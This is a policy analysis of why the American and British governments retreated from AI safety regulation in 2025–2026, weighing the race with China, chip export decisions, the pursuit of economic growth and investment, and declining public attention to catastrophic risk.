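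The argument against safety rules goes like this:

1. Leadership in AI will bring so much military and economic power that the United States must not let China overtake it.
2. Safety rules slow American companies enough to endanger their lead.
3. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
4. So the United States should drop the rules.

The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated assumption that losing ground to China would be worse than the accidents and attacks the rules might prevent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it would defeat its own purpose by making the United States less secure.

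### What the lead is worth

A lead matters most if AI can soon improve itself, because a small head start could then grow very quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that such a system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would work even against a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any advantage.

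Some of Trump's advisers did not believe in this kind of take-off. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that it wasn't happening. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. That is a reasonable commercial aim, but a short delay is much less dangerous if no company is about to leave its rivals behind for good, and a 90-day review is then unlikely to decide the contest.

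The size of the American lead is uncertain. In September 2026, Trump put it at about a year. At the start of that year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Abiri reports that the performance gap shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, but his figures end in 2025, and percentage gaps can also shrink because a test has become too easy for all the leading models. The Straits Times mentions Moonshot AI among the newer Chinese developers challenging the American lead.

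Abiri concludes that a lead this short is not worth losing safety rules for, since China would soon have the same abilities anyway. But a short lead is also easier to lose, so someone who values it highly should worry more about delay when China is seven months behind than when it is three years behind.

People who fear an AI catastrophe can also want a lead over China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that with a healthy lead the United States could "cash in" some of it, spend a few months on extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, and still stay ahead. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that China would stand by while this happened, or that an American government would choose to use its lead this way. The second doubt fits Trump, who called a year's lead "a lot" but refused to use any of it.

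### What a rule costs in time

How much a rule reduces the United States' lead over China depends on whether it delays a release or slows research. Suppose the lead is 12 months and the government reviews each new model for 30 days before release. The company can work on its next model during the review, so the lead in released models falls to about 11 months and stays there.

A rule that made American research 10% slower would be worse, because its effects would accumulate. If China kept advancing at the old American pace, the United States would lose 1.2 months of its lead every year. A 12-month lead would last ten years, and a 7-month lead almost six. These numbers assume that nothing else changes, and even a small slowdown would be more serious if AI improved itself. Still, the effect on the American lead depends on which rule officials are discussing.

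Under the reporting rule that Trump revoked on his first day, companies could release a model without waiting for a government response, so the rule was not a review and did not slow them down. Filing the reports probably took no more than a few days of staff time.

Abiri goes further, arguing that good rules can speed innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that the rules' effects on competitiveness were generally small. This evidence is only suggestive for AI, because few of the industries studied replaced their main products every few months, as AI companies do.

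### Whether China would slow down

China already regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than Biden did. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content.

These rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control over what people read, and do little to prevent a catastrophe. American politicians knew about this aim. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, includes a complaint that China wanted its AI to "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party". But the required assessment still takes time, and China kept it while its companies were trying to catch up. China was therefore willing to accept some delay for the sake of something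 its leaders cared about.

It is less clear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI. It mostly aims to spread AI through industry, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a large state project to build AGI would probably require.

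However, public plans are weak evidence of what a secretive government intends, and companies can race without being told to. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China might race harder if its companies had more money and chips. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI alone. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on advanced chips, according to IT Brief UK.

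China has also agreed to some limits. Kraus notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. Neither country gave up much, because neither wanted AI to control its nuclear weapons. A slowdown in frontier AI would require both to give up far more and would be much harder to verify.

### DeepSeek and the order of events

If news about China caused the turn away from AI safety, deregulation should have come after that news. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, apparently at much lower cost, and within days it caused record losses in Nvidia's share price. Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

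Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out, but he had promised to do so thirteen months earlier, and the Republican platform's passage on the order had not mentioned China. Order 14179, which began the wider removal of Biden's policies, followed on 23 January, before Nvidia's shares fell. Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", Transformer reports. He may have believed this, but he was defending a decision Trump had already made.

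R1 could have influenced what came later. Vance gave his Paris speech three weeks after its release. In May, supporters of the proposed suspension of state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, and in July the White House titled its Action Plan "Winning the Race". But such arguments did not depend on R1. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

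Companies had used the argument for even longer. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

Biden's officials were also preoccupied with the rivalry. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with his senior team came back to China, yet the same officials kept the reporting rule until their last day. The rivalry was therefore about as strong just before the policy change as just after it, and cannot explain the change by itself. It could have contributed only if the new officials drew a different conclusion from it.

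### Selling chips to China

If a government feared losing to China, we would expect it to act on that fear even when doing so cost American companies money. Chip sales to China are the best test, because an American company, Nvidia, sells the most advanced chips and Chinese developers badly want them.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal Biden's worldwide chip rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The older controls on China stayed in force. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their* (2025) listed Nvidia among the winners from rethinking the rule, along with countries such as India, Singapore and Malaysia, which would have faced caps. The diplomatic complaint was fair, but the repeal also removed a limit on computing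 power going to places from which smugglers might send chips to China.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China to comply with Biden's export limits. The government's policy on it changed twice in four months. In April 2025 Trump's officials required a licence to export it, which Nvidia said would cost the company about $5.5 billion. In July they agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

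Officials justified the sales by saying they would keep China dependent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) offers some support for this argument, concluding that Biden's controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

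Critics replied that China would build its own chip industry anyway, so the sales would give its developers more computing power without making them dependent for long. China's government had pursued self-sufficiency in chips for years, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20. Dario Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Giving the US Treasury 25% of the revenue didn't address the critics' concerns either, because it wouldn't stop the chips from helping the Chinese military.

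Rendall and his colleagues take the loosening of controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. But that inference depends on what the country was trying to win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes preparing for a war fought with AI, which calls for strict controls, from seeking economic supremacy, which is more like competing for oil. A government seeking economic supremacy could sensibly sell chips to China. The table compares Trump's decisions with both aims.

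| Decision | Effect on American companies | Would it help in a military race? | Would it help win markets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Lost sales | Yes | No |
| Repeal of the worldwide chip rule, May 2025 | More sales | Probably not | Yes |
| Permission to sell the H20, July 2025 | More sales | No | Yes |
| $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas, September 2025 | Higher costs | No | No |
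| Permission to sell the H200, December 2025 | More sales | No | Yes |
| Refusal to discuss the best chips with China, September 2026 | Possible lost sales | Yes | No |

Neither aim explains every decision, although winning markets fits the chip sales well. Trump's officials treated the lead over China as a matter of national survival when they opposed a review of new models, but as a matter of market share when Nvidia wanted to sell chips. American companies benefited both times, as we would expect if China was partly a justification.

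Some government decisions hurt companies, which is evidence against the view that rivalry with China was only a pretext for pleasing industry. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) points to the conditions on H200 sales and the restrictions on shipping American machinery to chip factories in China.

### Cuts that did not make companies faster

If fear of China drove the policy, we would expect officials to have cut the rules that slowed companies most and left the others alone. Some of their choices fit this. They tried hardest to stop state AI laws, which could impose real duties on developers, and they kept voluntary tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons.

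Other choices would not help an American company release a model before a Chinese competitor. The Action Plan proposed deleting diversity and similar topics from NIST guidance that companies were already free to ignore. The order against "woke AI" added a condition for companies that sell to the government. Both make sense as responses to the political quarrel over bias.

Some cuts may even have harmed the American effort. Rendall and his colleagues note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. These included most of the government's AI specialists, many of them recently hired. Officials who put the race with China above everything else would probably have spared them.

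### Who promoted the race

Several scholars think American companies and their allies largely created the idea of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises his view as being that the United States and China are not really racing at present, and that American companies have used the story to attract resources and justify weaker regulation. His claim is about a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance, and he does not deny that the two countries compete in AI as they do in other technologies.

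Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article, later traced how companies used the story. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. The study of Senate hearings found that senators began linking American values to unfettered AI after industry witnesses had done so. The AI Now Institute calls the supposed arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government support.

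Some people who promoted the idea of a race with China also worried about AI safety. Transformer names CSET and RAND among the groups that shaped Biden's thinking about China and AGI. Open Philanthropy funded both groups and is also Transformer's main funder. Amodei wanted tighter chip controls for similar reasons. These people generally used the race to argue for keeping chips from China, and many of them also wanted safety rules at home. Belief in a race leads to deregulation only if someone also thinks the rules are burdensome or useless.

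Officials may have sincerely feared China even though companies profited from that fear. Biden's officials imposed chip controls in 2022 that cost American companies money, which they are unlikely to have done if they were pretending. At a private dinner before the election, Trump reportedly stressed the need to beat China. The Straits Times reported, citing people who described internal discussions, that his officials were wary of undercutting the American lead over China. Rendall and his colleagues also accept that some promoters of the race probably believe in it.

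A sincere belief that the US is in an AI race with China can still be mistaken. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a warning from a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays that talk of an arms race can be self-fulfilling. This could happen if Chinese officials read American plans for "dominance" and decide they have to race too. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of Trump's Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

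### The talks of September 2026

Trump met Xi in Washington two weeks after claiming a one-year lead. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both but said only that it "respects" the American wording.

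US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer compared the planned US-China communication channel for AI incidents to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin. He also said that advanced chips, "the crown jewels of American technology", were not part of the talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two countries would share.

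The talks are a useful test of the claim that America can't slow down because China won't. Someone who sincerely regretted having to race should want to find out whether China would accept a verifiable joint slowdown. Xi gave Trump an opening by saying that AI should remain "under human control", though the remark required no concession from Xi, who also resisted calls to slow down. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports that Trump had signalled before the meeting that Washington did not want to slow development. This suggests that his main aim was to win, and that he would have opposed a slowdown even if China had offered to join it.

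## Pressure for economic growth

Governments can also turn away from AI safety because they need investment, whether or not they are racing China. In Britain, growth was weak and borrowing was expensive when ministers put AI at the centre of their economic plans. The American economy was doing well, but by late 2025 officials believed much of its growth came from building data centres. Both governments therefore had a reason not to upset AI companies, even if they thought AI was as dangerous as ever.

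### How investment gives companies power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this kind of influence in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, he argued that governments want output to keep rising but have little control over company owners. A government can't order a firm to build a factory, so it has to make building one attractive, for example with subsidies or tax rebates. Firms don't win every negotiation, but a government that leaves them deeply unhappy risks an economic slowdown.

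Businesses have influence over governments that want their investment, which political scientists call the structural power of business. Unlike lobbying or donations, it doesn't require a company to do anything. Suppose an American firm is deciding whether to build a £10 billion data centre in Britain or France. A British minister might postpone a safety law for fear that it would lead the firm to choose France, even if the firm has never mentioned the law. The minister will value the investment more if the economy is stagnant and the government can't afford to invest much itself.

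This kind of power is hard to prove, because it involves no meetings or letters that could serve as evidence. It can also seem to explain too much. If employers are so privileged, Paster asks in *Theory*, how did capitalist countries come to adopt social benefits and workers' rights that raise labour costs? *The Power of Business in America* (1983) notes that the United States passed as many federal consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous 75 years. It also describes the 1974–75 recession as probably the low point of American business's political influence, so a weak economy does not always make governments give way to business.

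Lindblom thought governments could offset strict rules with financial help. A country could require safety tests and offer cheap land or electricity in return, much as Biden did in his last week in office. If structural power explains the turn away from AI safety, officials must have believed that companies would reject such a bargain, or that offering it was not worth the risk.

### Britain at the turn of 2025

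Britain's growth problem long predated its Labour government. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, traces two decades of slowing growth mainly to weak productivity. In *United Kingdom* (2025), IMF staff forecast growth of just 1.2% for 2025 and 1.4% for 2026.

The UK economy was briefly the fastest-growing in the G7 in early 2024, but growth fell to zero in the third quarter, according to the Resolution Foundation's *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook Q1 2025* (2025). Public debt was close to 100% of GDP, and interest on it cost more than £100 billion a year.

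Then government borrowing became more expensive. On 9 January 2025, the yield on ten-year UK government bonds reached its highest level since 2008. This yield is roughly the interest rate the government pays to borrow for ten years. *What's driven the recent rise in UK government bond yields*, published by the CBI, an employers' group, adds that 30-year yields were the highest since 1998 and that the pound fell at the same time.

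Chancellor Rachel Reeves had left herself a margin of only £9.9 billion against her main budget rule. If British output were 1% (about £29 billion) higher and the government took a little over a third of the increase in tax, it would gain roughly £10 billion. Slightly faster growth could therefore double her margin without a tax rise, so any credible promise of growth was very valuable to her.

The acute trouble in the bond market was brief. Ten-year yields peaked at 4.91% on 13 January (Handelsbanken, 2025) and had dropped significantly by the 15th (Fortune, 2025). The Resolution Foundation thought the markets' worries about the public finances were overdone.

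### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The sell-off in UK government bonds can't have caused the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Prime Minister Keir Starmer published the plan on the day yields peaked, but he had commissioned it within days of winning the July 2024 election, and ITPro's *UK government launches AI 'action plan' to drive national adoption* reported that the recommendations were due that September. The sell-off may have affected how Starmer presented the plan, since the Financial Times reported that he hoped to recover from a week in which market turmoil had damaged his economic plans.

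Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped the previous government organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. His 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030 and "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to electricity. Starmer promised to take forward all 50, though he had reservations about two.

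Starmer's argument was very close to Lindblom's. He wrote in the Financial Times that growth in AI "cannot be state-led" and that the government's job was to create the right conditions. In the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), he said the industry needed a government "on their side". In the same press release, the government announced that three companies would invest £14 billion and create 13,250 jobs.

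The law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) that ministers described the UK government's AI plan as focusing less on safety and more on growth. RUSI, a defence think tank, asks in *Shifting the UK's AI Focus* whether the economic ambitions came at the expense of safety. But Clifford had recommended expanding the AI Safety Institute, and the government agreed.

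On the day Starmer launched his growth plan, ministers were still promising to consult on a law for the most powerful AI models. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), its official response to Matt Clifford's recommendations, gave two reasons for the law: legal certainty would "help kickstart growth", and the country needed protection from the "critical risks" of the next generation of models. Ministers also planned to make the AI Safety Institute a statutory body.

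### Where the growth estimate came from

The British government claimed that fully embracing AI could raise the country's productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and credited the figure to the IMF. It probably came from an IMF range of 0.9% to 1.5% a year, which Bloomberg reported in *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024). In *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, the Tony Blair Institute had already urged the new government to rely on AI for growth. It quoted the top of the IMF's range but warned that nobody knew when the gains would arrive.

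Starmer's government also used the top of the range. An extra 1.5% a year makes an economy about 16% larger after ten years, while 0.9% makes it about 9% larger. In a £2.9 trillion economy, 16% is about £460 billion. Dividing that by ten gives £46 billion, close to the "average £47 billion" a year that ministers advertised, so their figure seems to be the average amount added to output each year, on top of earlier years' gains.

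By 2026 the IMF's own economists expected much less. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1% to 0.5% a year, and their main model gives a total gain of 1.4% after ten years, or about £40 billion. These figures exclude gains from extra investment in equipment, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Estimates for advanced economies range from below 1% to 35% over a decade. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* gives a figure of £55–140 billion in 2030, which its analysts call highly uncertain.

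A high estimate of growth from AI makes safety rules look expensive. If a rule reduced the gains from AI by 1%, it would cost £4.6 billion a year by the tenth year under the government's estimate, but only £0.4 billion under the later one. Ministers who believed the government's estimate could reject a rule they would accept if they believed the later one.

### The delayed AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the British government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it did not include a bill to do so. That November, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said he would legislate within a year and make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

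The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill until at least the summer. Its sources said ministers wanted to align with Trump's administration and worried that regulation could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is the best evidence that structural power delayed the bill, but the sources are unnamed. In public, the government said it was still refining its proposals.

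In June the government delayed the bill again, by at least a year. The explanation this time was that Kyle wanted a more comprehensive law that also covered copyright, which musicians and other artists were fighting the government over. The copyright dispute was a real problem, but ministers could have introduced a short bill on testing frontier models without resolving it. Combining the two meant that safety rules had to wait until a much harder dispute was settled.

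| British decision | Did officials publicly give growth as a reason? |
|---|---|
| Commissioning the Action Plan, July 2024 | Yes |
| Accepting the plan, 13 January 2025 | Yes, along with better public services |
| Promising to consult on an AI law, 13 January 2025 | Yes, as a reason to legislate, along with protection from critical risks |
| Renaming the institute, February 2025 | Partly, though Kyle mainly stressed security |
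| First reported delay of the bill, February 2025 | No, only unnamed sources mentioned investment |
| Second delay, June 2025 | No, the stated aim was a broader bill |

The official record is therefore clear about why Britain promoted AI but much less clear about why it delayed regulation. The government could have promoted AI and still passed the bill. Bond yields were high when the government published the plan, but no minister cited them as a reason to abandon safety rules.

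The promised law also doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Companies had announced £25 billion for British data centres between the election and January 2025, when Labour was publicly committed to regulating frontier models. They then announced the £14 billion on the same day that the government promised to consult. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Chris Lehane of OpenAI both praised the Action Plan in the UK government's press release. However, most of the money came from companies that build or run data centres, whereas the law would have applied to developers like Anthropic and OpenAI.

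### American investment and the position in 2026

The largest promises came in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. American technology companies pledged about £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft, and OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project to run its models on British computers. The two governments also signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, which was not legally binding. It provided for cooperation between their AI testing bodies, so Britain could seek American investment without giving up testing.

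A British law on frontier models would mostly have affected American companies, so the government's wish for growth is hard to separate from its wish to please Trump. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that Britain was aligning itself with American priorities. But she reports that Britain helped lead two joint tests by the international network of institutes, while the United States stayed out of the network's second and third exercises. Britain was evidently willing to differ from Washington on research, which put no duties on American companies.

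The investment proved less secure than the announcements suggested. In December 2025 the United States suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal in a wider trade dispute that included food standards and Britain's digital services tax. Bellon and colleagues report that OpenAI later paused Stargate UK, citing energy costs and the regulatory environment. Parliament had not passed a frontier AI law, so postponing the law was not enough to keep the project going.

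Other obstacles probably mattered more. Britain had the highest electricity prices in the G7, and some data centres faced waits of up to five years for a grid connection. The government has since reformed planning rules and the connection queue. These reforms make it easier to build data centres without changing how companies test their models.

By early 2026 the government said it had completed 38 of the plan's 50 actions. It had also provided £240 million for the AI Security Institute. Ministers had little money to spare, so this funding suggests they were still worried about AI. It also fits structural power well, because taxpayers pay for research, while a binding rule puts costs on the companies whose investment the government wants. When Bellon and colleagues finished their paper in June, Britain was still relying on its existing laws and regulators instead of an AI act.

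### The American boom

The US economy, by contrast, had grown by 2.8% in 2024, and AI companies were already investing heavily there. American officials had more reason to worry about losing that investment than about attracting more.

Estimates of how much that investment contributed to growth vary widely. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth over the first nine months of the year to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

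Imports are the main reason for the difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count a company's spending on servers as investment and then subtract the equipment that came from abroad. The direct contribution of AI investment to growth in a given year is therefore roughly

(rise in AI investment − rise in imports of AI equipment) ÷ previous year's GDP

Suppose American companies spend $300 billion more on AI than they did the year before, in a $30 trillion economy. If they buy everything at home, that adds 1 percentage point to growth. If they spend $200 billion of the increase on chips and servers from Taiwan and elsewhere, it adds only a third of a point, and if they spend all of it on imports, it adds nothing. Hatzius subtracted imports, but the two higher estimates include them. In 2026, too, even a very large increase in spending could add little to American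 output if most of it goes to imports.

Furman's figure also includes ordinary office computers and software, and it covers six months when the rest of the economy was unusually weak. A contribution of 1 percentage point is all of the growth in an economy growing at 1%, but only a third in one growing at 3%. Furman thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other growth, perhaps replacing about half of what AI had added.

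None of these figures fully measures how much a collapse would hurt. Rising technology shares made many Americans richer and more willing to spend, so a crash could cause a recession even if building data centres had added little to GDP directly.

Officials talked as if the AI boom were fragile. On 18 November 2025, Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and that state regulation threatened this growth. A draft of his order against state AI laws leaked the next day. Less than a week later, David Sacks cited a newspaper report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He warned that a reversal could cause a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards."

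Sacks's warning is good evidence that at least one influential adviser feared disrupting the boom. But he had opposed most AI regulation before these estimates became widely known, so the warning is weaker evidence that this fear changed his position. The boom may have strengthened the campaign against state laws and the resistance to reviewing models in 2026, but it came too late to explain why Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

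Trump protected the AI boom when he exempted computers, servers and chips from his broad tariffs in April 2025. The exemption also covered smartphones, so he was presumably thinking of consumers too. He took less care to protect the boom when he imposed the visa fee that raised AI companies' hiring costs.

### Whether economic strain predicts the turn

If economic strain caused the turn away from AI safety, governments under less strain should have turned away less. The United States fits this pattern poorly because it abolished an existing safety requirement, while Britain, whose economy was growing less than half as fast, only failed to pass a new one. South Korea fits better because its government debt was only about half of GDP and its legislature passed an AI law with some safety duties in December 2024. But South Korea's growth was slowing too, so low debt may not be why it passed the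 law.

Britain was already under similar economic pressure when it hosted the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The economy was in a mild recession, productivity had been weak for years, and ten-year bond yields were around 4.5%, not far below their January 2025 peak. Yet the Conservative government had decided that leading the world on AI safety would be good for the country. Weak growth can therefore explain why governments wanted AI investment, but something else must have persuaded them that safety rules would drive it away.

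The explanation also becomes too flexible if it covers both countries. Britain supposedly avoided rules because its growth was weak and it needed investment, while the United States avoided them because its growth was strong and it already had the investment. If weak and strong growth both lead to the same policy, growth explains very little. It would be easier to test whether governments avoid rules when they depend on AI companies in particular. That fits the United States in late 2025, but Britain was already seeking AI investment when its ministers promised a law.

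Governments could have pursued growth without dropping safety rules. Bellon and colleagues expect most of the gains to come from businesses that use AI rather than those that build it. A law that made a handful of developers test their largest models would put almost no duties on a bank or hospital using those models. The law could still slow growth if developers withheld new models from Britain, which is a serious risk for a country that relies on foreign models.

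Surveys suggest that unclear rules are a bigger problem for users. Regulation is never the main barrier to AI adoption for British businesses overall, though larger firms and those in regulated sectors often mention it. Firms are unsure who is liable for an AI system's mistakes and what copyright law allows. Bellon and colleagues estimate that halving regulatory constraints and training more AI specialists could together raise the gains from AI by two-thirds. Clearer laws could provide part of that increase, as ministers had argued when they promised the bill.

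In mid-2025, 34% of British businesses used AI, compared with 36% in the United States and 37% in the European Union, which had the strictest AI law of the three. There is no sign in these figures that Britain's lighter approach had put its businesses ahead in adopting AI. However, most of the EU law's duties had not yet taken effect, so the figures can't show that strict rules are harmless.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone points to measures that could appeal to a government focused on growth, such as using AI to develop vaccines against engineered pathogens, or giving officials the expertise to follow new models. She also recommends preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids and other essential services. A government short of money has a particularly good reason to prepare, because it would have to pay for much of the recovery.

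## Fading attention to a catastrophe that had not happened

Governments can also neglect a danger because officials, journalists and voters have moved on to other subjects. By the Paris summit of February 2025, about twenty months had passed since leading researchers warned that AI might cause human extinction, and no such catastrophe had happened. If fading attention explains the turn away from AI safety, interest in the risk should have fallen by 2025, and safety policy should have recovered when interest returned in 2026.

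### Downs's five stages

Political scientists call the amount of attention an issue gets its salience. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic problems rises and falls in five stages, even if the problem remains largely unsolved:

1. A bad situation exists and alarms some experts, but most people have not noticed it.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and politicians promise a quick solution.
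3. People slowly realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The issue gets little attention apart from brief revivals, but agencies and programmes from the second stage usually survive.

AI safety followed this sequence fairly closely. A few researchers had worried about AI for years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* reports that hundreds of scientists, executives and politicians signed public warnings in spring 2023, the starkest being a 22-word statement on extinction. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit followed within six months.

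The costs became clearer in 2024, when companies fought California's SB 1047. Techdirt's *2024* describes an "AI panic" that peaked and then fell that year, and treats SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as cautionary tales. This account is a hostile critic's impression, but it matches Downs's third and fourth stages.

AI fits the theory less well in two ways. Downs thought that conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed, as with poverty and racism in the United States. The warnings of 2023 were mostly about AI systems not yet built, so attention may have peaked long before the danger did. Downs also expected a minority of people to suffer from the problem throughout. Because no AI catastrophe had happened, there were no victims to keep campaigning after everyone else lost interest.

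His fifth stage fits the AI safety institutes well. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the theory on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. They found that when governments had created bodies at a peak of interest, they typically replaced them later with new ones working on similar problems. In the five policy areas where they could compare organisational activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. By this standard, renaming the American institute was a normal result of declining interest, and closing it would have been more unusual.

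### What the counts show

The available counts do not show that attention to AI risk fell in 2025. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) searched the full archive of The Wall Street Journal for articles about AI-related risk. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

Companies also wrote about AI risk much more often. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 4.8% of company annual reports mentioned it in 2022 and 9.8% in 2023, although most of the 2023 reports covered financial years ending in 2022. By 2025 the share was 41.2%, or 643 of 1,561 reports. Incomplete figures for 2026 suggest that the share was still rising.

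*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measured the original alarm by comparing news articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers looked for words about danger, such as "risk", "harm" and "safe". They found more references to unspecified "AI risks".

| What researchers counted | Period | Share at the start | Share at the end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
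| Wall Street Journal articles about AI-related risk | 2016 to 2025 | 0.31% | 7.70% | *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* |
| Company annual reports that mention AI risk | 2020 to 2025 | 2.8% | 41.2% | *The AI Risk Observatory* |
| AI news articles with language about danger | Six months before and after ChatGPT's release | 37.7% | 44.8% | *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* |

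All three counts cover much more than catastrophe. A company that warns shareholders about AI, for example, may be thinking of lawsuits or stronger competitors. Attention to extinction could therefore have fallen while the totals rose. Suppose 4% of a newspaper's articles were about AI risk in 2023 and 10% of those mentioned extinction, or 0.4% of all articles. If coverage of AI risk then rose to 7.7% of articles but only 2% of those mentioned extinction, the share of all articles mentioning it would have fallen to about 0.15%.

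Nobody seems to have published a count of extinction warnings, in the press or in Congress, that covers both 2023 and 2025. The closest evidence is *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which sorted Swedish press articles by the type of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased much more than articles about long-term ones. Warnings of catastrophe may have been a small part of the coverage even at the height of the alarm.

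The US Senate's interest also spread to other harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers six hearings by one subcommittee, which are too few to show a trend. The first three were about general rules for AI, the next two were about journalism and election deepfakes, and industry insiders testified at the last.

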